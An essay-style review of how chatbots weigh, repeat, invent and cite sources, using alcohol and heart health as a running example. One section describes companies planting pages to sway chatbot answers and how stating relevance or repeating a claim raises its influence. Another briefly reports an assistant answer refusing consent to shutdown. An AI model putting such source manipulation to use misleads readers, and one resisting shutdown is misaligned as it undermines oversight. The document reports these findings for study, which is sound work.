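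Guan then had the villagers explain other events. Five models gave the better forecaster an advantage of 18 to 30 points on natural explanations, such as a fever caused by conditions in the goat pens. The advantage was at most 6 points on spiritual explanations, such as a fever caused by spirits of the burial ground. The models already found the spiritual claims very unlikely, which left less room for a difference. But for four of the five, the gap between natural and spiritual explanations remained when Guan asked them to answer as residents of a village that believed in spirits. Limiting trust by subject in this way seems sensible, since skill at predicting a river is poor evidence of knowledge about spirits. Similarly, a newspaper's record on politics is limited evidence about its reporting on alcohol and the heart.

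Some models respond badly to a record of failure, however. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions, and found that a dog's opinion moved three small models about as much as a friend's. They also told two of the models how accurate a predictor was. Suppose a predictor is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. Its choice of X should then multiply the odds that X is right by

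$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

A hint that the answer is X should change nothing if its accuracy is 25 per cent, and should rule X out if its accuracy is zero. In both cases the models became substantially more likely to choose X. They became less likely to choose it when told in the hint that the answer was not X, so they could use negative information if it was explicit enough. Guo and colleagues used models with only two or three billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

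The findings seem to conflict, since Schuster and colleagues found a strong preference for some sources and Ashkinaze and colleagues found almost none. The most likely explanation is that models respond much more to obvious differences in the kind of source than to differences between one news site and another. If a search about alcohol returns a health ministry's advice and an anonymous post, a model will probably favour the ministry, but there is little reason to expect it to favour a careful local paper over a careless famous one.

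### Claims that no source made

Each claim so far has had a source of some kind, but models also produce false statements that come from no source, usually called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

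Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not read a person's birthday cannot work it out. Suppose a training collection contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once. Many other people's birthdays are then probably missing. A method devised by Alan Turing uses the share of single appearances, here 20 per cent, to estimate the share of further birthday statements that would concern people missing from the collection. If a base model faithfully imitates such text, about 20 per cent of the birthdays it states will be for these people, and it will have to guess the dates.

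Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the error rate *e*. For birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong for each person, the bound is

$$e \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *s* is the share of training statements whose subject appears only once, *N* is the number of statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. With 100 million statements, a share of 20 per cent and no such departure, the model must get at least 18 per cent wrong. With only one million statements, the third term is much larger and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8 per cent.

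Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a further assumption, the earlier version guarantees nothing once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it.

The newer bound assumes that everything in the training text is true, so perfectly reliable sources do not guarantee reliable answers. But the bound applies to base models and to facts without a pattern, and a model can escape it by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-trained models still guess because of the tests developers use. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining.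 They propose telling models to answer only above a stated confidence *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. If *t* is 90 per cent, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80 per cent confident would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, by answering, so it should abstain.

Thousands of texts discuss whether wine protects the heart, so a model is unlikely to invent its answer to that question. It is more likely to invent the dose used in one small trial, or the title of the article that reported it. Reynolds also expects a model's memory to fail on such details, because training preserves the general patterns of human writing better than particular quotations, names and identifiers. Retrieval should help most with these details.

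### What changes in retelling

An answer can also distort a good source. The analysis of 107 studies concerned deaths from all causes, and a reader asking about the heart needs to know that. The result passes from the analysts to a journalist, then to the model, and then to the reader. If this qualification survives each of the three retellings nine times in ten, it will reach the reader 73 per cent of the time.

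Some details are more likely to disappear than others. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023), Acerbi and Stubbersfield had ChatGPT retell stories that researchers had earlier used in experiments with people. Like people, it tended to preserve negative, threatening and stereotypical content over other material. That model is long out of date, but a current model with a similar bias would be more likely to keep an alarming claim about alcohol than a reassuring one.

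Retelling can also remove the signs that a text was never meant seriously. Ahdritz and Kleiman recall that, soon after its full release, Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza and eating rocks, apparently because of joking posts on Reddit and articles in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The system made jokes that were never testimony look like advice.

### Pages written to sway answers

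Some people now write pages mainly for chatbots to read. In *Companies are getting AI chatbots to smear their competitors*, Stokel-Walker describes a test by Hard Numbers, a media relations agency, which asked AI systems 50 questions about whether there was any reason not to choose a particular supplier of business software. Material published by a competitor influenced 70 per cent of the responses. One answer about folk CRM, a customer-management program, drew on a review by its rival OnePageCRM that called folk CRM "too expensive" and "too lean".

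The agency's questions asked for objections, which competitors are especially keen to supply, so the figure for ordinary questions may be lower. A competitor's influence also does not make an answer false, and OnePageCRM told Stokel-Walker that its claims came from folk's public documentation and that it stood by their accuracy. But someone who reads only a balanced-looking summary may not know that a rival wrote part of it, whereas a visitor to OnePageCRM's website can see whose page it is and allow for that.

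The search consultant Lily Ray told Stokel-Walker that companies also trade favourable places in one another's lists of recommended products, and that many post material they don't expect the average person to read. The experiments on source weighting suggest why these tactics could work. Wan and colleagues raised a passage's influence by stating that it was about the question, and Schuster and colleagues raised a claim's influence by showing it twice. A group of wine merchants could use both methods by publishing twenty web pages titled "Is moderate drinking good for the heart?"

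Retrieval would then make the answer worse than one from memory, because the model would read new pages whose authors had revised them to sell wine. Developers can partly reduce this weakness. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to treat a repeated claim like one that appeared once, and also instructed it to consider its sources' credibility. Together these cut the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent, while instructions alone usually left the repeated claim with too much influence.

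## When agreement among sources or among models is evidence

Twenty web pages by a group of wine merchants are poor evidence that wine protects the heart, even if they all agree. If twenty cardiologists had studied the question separately and reached the same conclusion, their agreement would be much stronger evidence. On the summative reading, a chatbot's answer reports what many people have said, but this is a reason to believe the answer only if their agreement is evidence that they are right.

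### Condorcet's theorem

The classic argument that numbers help is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it concerns a majority vote between two options and assumes that the voters are competent and independent. Competent judges are each more likely to be right than wrong. Judges are independent if, whatever the truth is, one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. If *n* is an odd number of judges and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

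$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose that 11 judges vote independently on whether light drinking protects the heart, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 judges, the figure rises to about 98 per cent. But if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25 per cent of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure.

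Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) reject the theorem's apparent implication that a huge crowd of slightly competent people is almost infallible, because real voters violate its assumption of independence. They prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds do better than small groups but are still fallible. In a later review, *Jury Theorems* (2016), they argue that the assumptions of independence and competence are in tension.

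Researchers become competent partly by learning the same methods, so several teams can make the same mistake without copying one another. Early studies of alcohol, for example, counted former drinkers as non-drinkers. If several teams repeated that mistake, their results would agree because of it.

### What correlation and copying cost

Statisticians measure how far judges err together by the correlation *r* between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err on the same questions. Suppose that each of *n* judges errs with probability *e*. The share of judges who are wrong varies from question to question, and *SLMJury* (2026) gives its variance as

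$$\frac{e(1-e)}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)r]$$

For *m* independent judges, the variance would be *e*(1 − *e*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If 100 judges have an average correlation *r* of 0.2, the effective number of independent judges is 100/20.8, or about 5. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so a million such judges would still count as only five. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes the same limit for panels of language models. Five independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 68 per cent of the time. The 100 correlated judges, if each were equally accurate, would do roughly as well, though the exact figure depends on how their errors overlap.

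Independent reports support a claim more strongly than copies do, and likelihood ratios show by how much. A report has a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 if the source is three times as likely to make it when the claim is true as when it is false. A reader who starts with even odds and reads one such report should think the claim 75 per cent likely. Five independent reports raise the odds to 243 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3), or more than 99 per cent. If four of the five are copies that their publishers would have printed whether or not the claim was true, the odds stay at 3 to 1.

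Many publishers fall between these extremes. Their reprints add some evidence because they could have rejected the claim after checking it. Suppose four newspapers independently check a press release before reprinting it, and each check passes 90 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones. Each reprint then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5. With the original report's factor of 3, the odds are 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 15 to 1.

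### Agreement among training texts

When a chatbot answers from its weights, the reader cannot see how many texts are behind the answer or how correlated their errors are. Removing every duplicate from the training texts would still leave rewrites of the same press release, as well as studies that share a flaw. The probability of an answer therefore doesn't measure how many independent sources support it. Training may discount scattered mistakes, as it did in Krestnikov's experiments, but not a flaw that many studies share.

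Agreement is stronger evidence when a single mistake is unlikely to explain every report. If a genetic study and a study of drinkers' habits both found no heart benefit from drinking, miscounting former drinkers could explain at most one of the results. If a wine merchants' association and a temperance society agreed, their opposite interests would make a shared bias less likely. A chatbot would tell readers more by naming the studies and their methods than by saying "many sources agree".

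### Asking one model again

A reader might ask a chatbot the same question 11 times and trust the answer it gives most often. Developers use a similar method, called self-consistency, which generates several solutions and picks the most common answer. The answers to one question can be independent random draws, but they all come from the model's probabilities. Repeating the question therefore shows which answer the model is most likely to give, and that answer may be wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 11 independent answers will be correct about 25 per cent of the time, as in Condorcet's theorem.

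*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, in a test of 198 hard science questions, majority voting made one small model less likely to be right on 57 per cent of the questions and another on 66 per cent.

Larger models can be consistently wrong too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1. Fifty-three people on a graduate computing course had collected the answers by asking each question 50 times. On 77 per cent of the science questions, the largest version gave the same answer at least four times in five, and in 48 per cent of those cases that answer was wrong. More consistent answers were still somewhat more likely to be correct, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. Newer models answer many more of these questions correctly, but they can also repeat the mistakes they still make.

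Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly errors correlate across repeated answers. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which were asked to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. The median correlation between one model's repeated votes was 1.00. Taking the majority of three votes had almost no benefit over using a single vote.

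Asking a chatbot the same question again is useful when the answers differ. If it first denies that light drinking protects the heart and then says that it does, the reader learns that a single answer is a poor guide to what the model usually says. But if it gives the same answer every time, the reader learns much less about the heart than they would from the separate opinions of as many doctors.

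### Asking different models

Models from different companies learn from overlapping parts of the web, and their developers use similar training methods, so they may be less separate as witnesses than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Helm had 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models answering 12,032.

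When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to detect by comparing models.

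Suppose two models each answer 70 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be right 49 per cent of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 3 per cent of the time, so an answer they agreed on would be right about 94 per cent of the time. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong 20 per cent of the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same option three times in five. Both are then right 60 per cent of the time and they agree on a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time, so an answer they agree on is right about 83 per cent of the time. Their agreement is still evidence, because 83 per cent is higher than the 70 per cent for either model alone, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

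Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 examples, the average correlation between errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about many of them too. Unanimous answers were still right much more often than the panel's majority answers overall, which were correct 72.0 per cent of the time.

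Other researchers have compared majority votes with the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. *SLMJury* had small models judge whether other models' answers were correct, and *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had 11 models judge answers in conversations about images. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Task | Best single model | Majority vote |
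|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 90.5 | 84.3 |
| Relations between sentences, main set | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| Relations between sentences, second set | 84.2 | 77.7 |
| Judging whether answers are correct | 89.55 | 89.61 |
| Judging answers about images | 92.5 | 96.0 |

The legal test shows why adding models to a vote can fail to help. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Voting worked better for the image conversations, where the judges were unanimous on only 28 per cent of cases and a majority vote cancelled much of their individual leniency and bias.

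This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because readers seldom know in advance which model will do best. Kohli's nine models averaged 67.5 per cent on the main set, and the majority beat that average by 4.5 points. A reader who doesn't know which model to trust could therefore gain from consulting several. Someone who has questions with known answers may do better still by using them to train a method of combining the models' answers. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) reports 52.2 per cent for a simple majority, 55.6 for the best single model and 60.3 for a trained method.

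Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting on facts, common sense, expert-level questions and forecasts. They asked five open models each yes-or-no question 25 times and combined the answers in five ways, including a majority vote and votes weighted by the models' stated confidence. No method was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On the factual questions, voting among one model's own answers raised its accuracy from 74 to 80 per cent, while another's stayed at 80. But with only 100 factual questions, the margin of error was about eight points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

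The same researchers also gave models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Although there was no correct answer, some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, scoring as high as 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shared facts and misconceptions therefore cannot be the only reason models agree.

Li and Hai estimate how much error would remain however many models voted. They imagine that each model reaches a verdict from an underlying score, and that the scores have a correlation $\rho$. This is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves, so it does not belong in the effective-number formula. If each model is right with probability *p*, the majority's error rate approaches

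$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Open models from different families had an average $\rho$ of about 0.6. If each were right 80 per cent of the time, an unlimited number of them would still produce a wrong majority about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one model.

Agreement between models is the strongest evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write 12 solutions to each of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Choosing that model's most frequent answer solved 36.7 per cent of the problems. Choosing the answer favoured by a panel of four different models solved 56.7 per cent, the most any selection method could have achieved with those solutions. On four-option science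 questions, the gain was only 2.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance. All four models agreed on a wrong answer to 3 per cent of the science questions, but to none of the AIME problems.

"Does moderate drinking protect the heart?" is closer to the science questions, because it has few possible wrong answers and models that get it wrong can easily agree. A request for the title of a particular trial is closer to the mathematics problems, because two models that invent a title will probably invent different ones. An exact match therefore suggests that the title comes from somewhere outside the models, although the source could be a web page with the wrong title that both models drew on.

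### When a model's answer becomes a source

Models increasingly read text that other models wrote. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran an AI detector on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025 (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). The detector flagged 9.1 per cent of all the articles, and 11.7 per cent of the articles about health, as partly or wholly AI-generated.

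*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 about 24 per cent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The estimates come from a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and are corrected for the mistakes of AI-text detectors. The share ranged from 11.6 per cent on the sites most central to the web's network of links to 27.5 per cent on the least central.

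Chatbots also cite AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and a detector classed about 16 per cent of the sources the chatbots cited as AI-generated. These figures don't measure how often the pages are wrong, since a cardiologist who has AI tidy her English is still reporting her own findings.

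Several sources may agree only because they repeat the same mistake. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that the analysis of 107 studies found fewer heart attacks among light drinkers, when the analysis was about deaths from all causes. A wellness site publishes the answer, and three other sites have their own chatbots rewrite it. A second chatbot then searches the web, finds the four pages and reports that several sources agree. If the first answer favored the claim by 3 to 1, four independent reports of the same strength would favor it by 81 to 1, but these four still favor it by only 3 to 1 because they all come from that answer. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop, in which an AI system mistakes a fictional story about a company's collapse for news and other systems spread its report.

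Training can make the loop stronger. Suppose that 55 of 100 texts on a question contain the same mistake, and that a model trained on them always gives the more common answer. If people publish 100 of its answers, 155 of the 200 texts will contain the mistake, or 78 per cent. Another 200 answers from a model trained on that collection would raise the share to 89 per cent. A model that gave each answer in proportion to the texts would leave the share at about 55 per cent, but the number of mistaken texts would still double each time. The same process can spread a correct answer, but in either case the added texts provide no new evidence because nobody has investigated the question again.

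Dates could help a system recognise some of these copies. A text from before 2022 is very unlikely to repeat a chatbot's answer, and the earliest page to make a claim may be the source of the others. But a developer who relied only on older texts about alcohol would exclude the 2023 analysis along with the chatbots' mistakes, and would still include claims that people had copied from one another.

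Publishers rarely disclose AI writing, which limits how much labels can help. When Russell and colleagues checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand, only seven disclosed the use of AI. Detectors can partly make up for this, but their errors matter more when a system judges one page than when researchers estimate how much of the web is AI-written. Even an accurate "AI-generated" label identifies only who or what wrote the words. To count the four pages about heart attacks as one report, a system would also need to know that all four took the claim from the same chatbot answer.

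## What a model can disclose about where its answer came from

A reader who asks a chatbot where it got its answer about alcohol could be asking for any of four things. She may want the web pages the system retrieved before answering, or the training texts that contain the same words as the answer. She may want the training texts without which the model would have answered differently, or the company's instructions to the model, such as to play down the risks of wine. Chatbots that search the web can usually show her the pages. The other three are harder to get, and it is easy to mistake one of the four for another.

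Asking a model where its answer came from is not a reliable way to find out. The reply is also generated text, and the model has no record of its training to draw on. Marchal and colleagues warn that even the reasoning a model writes out may be a plausible explanation for an answer it had already reached.

### Retrieved pages and company instructions

When a system searches before answering, its software puts the pages it finds into the model's input, so the developer can keep an exact log of them. The links a reader sees are less dependable, because in many systems the model writes them as part of its answer and can attach a link to the wrong sentence.

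A log also includes pages that made no difference to the answer. To test whether a page mattered, a developer can remove it and run the question again, several times, because systems often choose their words partly at random. If the model says in nine out of ten runs that wine doesn't protect the heart when its input includes a cardiology review, but in only five out of ten when the review is removed, the review probably affected the answer. This test takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the model.

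Only the company can reliably disclose the instructions it gives a model. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about how their models should behave, but a wine retailer has little reason to publish the system prompt behind its chatbot. Published instructions show only what the company asked for. Measuring their effect requires comparing the model's answers with and without them. That is easy for a system prompt, but post-training changes the model's weights, and a developer can't simply switch those changes off.

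### Training texts that match the answer

A developer who has all of a model's training data can search that data for the words of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for the Allen Institute's open models. For OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, and it takes about four and a half seconds for an answer of average length.

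The search is fast because the developers sorted the data in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words, so that every occurrence of a phrase sits next to the others. Starting from each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data, and it drops any run that lies inside a longer one. It then looks for the most distinctive runs by multiplying together how common their tokens are:

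$$P(\text{run}) = p(t_1) \times p(t_2) \times \dots \times p(t_k)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the share of all training tokens that are *t*. A run of six tokens that each make up one per cent of the data scores $10^{-12}$, while a run of three that each make up one in 100,000 scores $10^{-15}$. Lower scores are better, so the shorter but rarer run ranks higher. The tool keeps about one run for every 20 tokens of the answer, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well their words match the whole exchange.

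A match can help a user check a fact. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in a training document, and a user could look up the web page it came from. But the documents are often only loosely relevant, and GPT-4o gave the top-ranked document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu, Blanton and colleagues also warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. For example, the words "wine protects the heart" could match an article that calls the idea a myth.

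Searching for exact words also misses any source that the model has paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, but in longer ones each new name interrupted the match, and the true source no longer ranked first. A model's paraphrase of a medical finding could obscure the source in the same way.

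The matches may also lie in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to a model's moral judgements. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86 per cent were in the model's reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and about 1 per cent in the decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than reasoning, which would explain part of the difference. Still, someone who traced these answers would have learned mostly where the wording of the reasoning came from, and very little about the source of the decision.

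### Training texts that influenced the answer

The direct way to find out whether an answer depended on a training text is to remove the text, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do this for billions of texts. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training text *z* on an answer *z*′ as

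$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z)$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the trained model's weights, and *L* is the penalty for predicting a text badly. Each $\nabla_\theta L$ is a gradient, a list of how fast the penalty rises as each weight increases. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average penalty over all the training data curves as the weights change. The formula estimates how the weights would shift if the text were missing, given how strongly the rest of the data constrains them. It then estimates how much that shift would change the penalty on the answer.

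Suppose a model had only one weight. A cardiologist's article has a gradient of −0.4, the answer "light drinking does not protect the heart" has a gradient of −0.3, and the curvature is 2. The influence is then −0.3 × ½ × −0.4, or 0.06. It is positive because training on the article or the answer would move the weight in the same direction, so removing the article would make the answer less likely. Dividing 0.06 by the number of training texts gives the predicted increase in the answer's penalty. With millions of texts, removing one article therefore usually makes almost no difference.

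For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The gradients are also hard to store. In a model of that size, the gradient for a single training text takes up 16 gigabytes, according to *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026). In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched 365 million passages, whose full gradients would have filled almost six billion gigabytes. They compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, and the resulting index still took up 87 terabytes. Those passages contained 160 billion tokens, less than 3 per cent of the amount used to pretrain Olmo 3. Storage requirements are falling, however. The method that Heo and colleagues propose needs less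 than 16 kilobytes per text, and it performed competitively with older methods that used over 100 times as much.

The estimates also have known errors. The formula assumes that training continued until no small change to the weights would lower the penalty, but developers usually stop earlier. With the standard corrections, the formula estimates something other than the effect of removing a text. The formula also considers texts one at a time, so it can miss their combined effect. If 50 websites carry the same article about wine, removing one copy may change almost nothing, even if the 50 copies together determined the answer.

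In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They traced an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its subject. In the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave its computer, Hal, behind. Influence was generally spread over many texts, so the method would not have traced a typical answer to a few writers. The researchers searched only a fraction of the training data. They also left out fine-tuning, so they did not measure the company's part in the answer.

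Researchers have since checked such estimates by retraining small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports training 270 models with different texts removed, and cautions that even this check does not show that influence scores predict how large an effect will be. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

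Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the texts with the highest scores were relevant. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that could have taught it certain facts, such as those naming both Warsaw and Poland. They looked at facts that only the first model had learned. Among the ten texts that scored highest for each fact, 19 per cent mentioned both things the fact connects and 66 per cent mentioned only one. The method did much better on some points of grammar, where up to 86 per cent of the top texts contained the relevant construction. A reader who wanted to know which authors taught a model a fact about alcohol would therefore get mostly related texts, but could not rely on them to identify the authors who reported the fact.

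### Support without influence

This result is poor partly because models do not always learn a fact from texts that contain it. Chang and colleagues compared ways of choosing ten relevant sentences for a fact from 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. They used 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, and checked whether any of the ten sentences supported the fact. They then trained their model for one more step on each chosen sentence and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

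| How the texts were chosen | At least one of the ten supports the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 77% | 0.41 |
| Estimated influence | 50% | 0.90 |
| Already known to support the fact | – | 0.52 |

Matching words found supporting texts better than the influence method did, but the texts that the influence method chose had more than twice the effect on the model. Those texts also had more effect than sentences already known to support the fact.

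In one example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the text with the highest influence score was about a different man, Alemayehu G. Mariam, who teaches political science in California. The model may have had no information about Shumye and guessed an Ethiopian city from his first name. If so, citing a page that reports Shumye's death in Addis Ababa would support the answer but mislead readers about how the model reached it.

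The experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Removing the sentences from which their Wikipedia model could have learned the facts lowered its accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. Both experiments used models much weaker than today's, and Chang and colleagues found that influence and support aligned more closely as models grew and trained for longer. A current model may depend more on texts that contain the facts it reports.

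Some systems look for sources only after they have written an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues mention the "double-check response" feature in Google's Gemini app, which highlights parts of a finished answer and shows similar results from Google Search. Those pages cannot have produced the answer, but they can still support it. A reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true can use a good page however the system found it.

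Finding a page that agrees with a claim is weak evidence for it, because the web contains a page in favour of almost anything. Suppose a system can find an agreeing page for 95 per cent of true claims and 80 per cent of false ones. Finding one then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to only 54 per cent. On alcohol and the heart, a system could easily find a page for either answer. The reader would see one link and might reasonably assume that the system had weighed the evidence before writing the sentence.

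### How accurate citations are

People can check whether a page supports a sentence by reading both. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, introduced two measures for this. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statements:

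$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{part}}}{N}$$

*N* is the number of citations, and $T_{\text{full}}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{\text{part}}$ is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

Suppose a chatbot writes three sentences about alcohol:

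- It reports that an analysis pooled 107 studies, and links to a news article that confirms this and to a wine shop's home page that does not mention it.
- It claims that light drinkers neither live longer nor have fewer heart attacks, and links to one page about length of life and another about heart attacks.
- It claims that red wine is safer than beer, and links to a page about the price of beer.

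Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 67 per cent. Three of the five links count as supporting, so precision is 60 per cent. Linking every sentence to every page on the web would give high recall and very low precision. An answer can score 100 per cent on both measures and still be false if the pages it cites are wrong.

Liu, Zhang and Liang used these measures on four search systems in early 2023 and found average recall of 51.5 per cent and average precision of 74.5 per cent. The systems whose answers people rated as more helpful tended to cite less accurately, with a correlation of −0.96, although four systems are too few to establish a rule. The researchers suspected that systems that copied closely from web pages cited accurately but included material people didn't need.

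*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a more recent audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge 2,709 answers about the news. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had produced the answers in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, and a significant problem with sourcing in 31 per cent. Usually the sourcing problem was that the cited source did not support the claim, that the answer had no sources, or that nobody could verify what the answer claimed about its sources.

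Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 18 per cent. In the BBC's own part of the study, 37 per cent of answers had a significant problem of any kind, down from 51 per cent in its earlier research.

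These percentages are not comparable with those from 2023, because the journalists judged whole answers rather than single sentences. If each sentence in a ten-sentence answer had an independent 4 per cent chance of a serious sourcing problem, about a third of answers would contain at least one. The broadcasters also had an interest in how assistants used the journalism they were judging, because it was their own. They had told the assistants to use it where possible.

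The EBU was still citing the study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The companies have since replaced the models in the study, so its figures are a poor guide to how often current assistants make these mistakes. Newer audits have looked beyond citations. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) reports that chatbots can get their facts right but fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. A check of citation recall and precision could miss that failure, since every sentence in such an answer might have a supporting link.

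### Words that nobody said

Some sourcing errors attribute words to real people who never said them. The EBU and BBC describe a case in which Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as the broadcaster's reporting. It also added the words "non, non" to a quotation from the programme and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the material.

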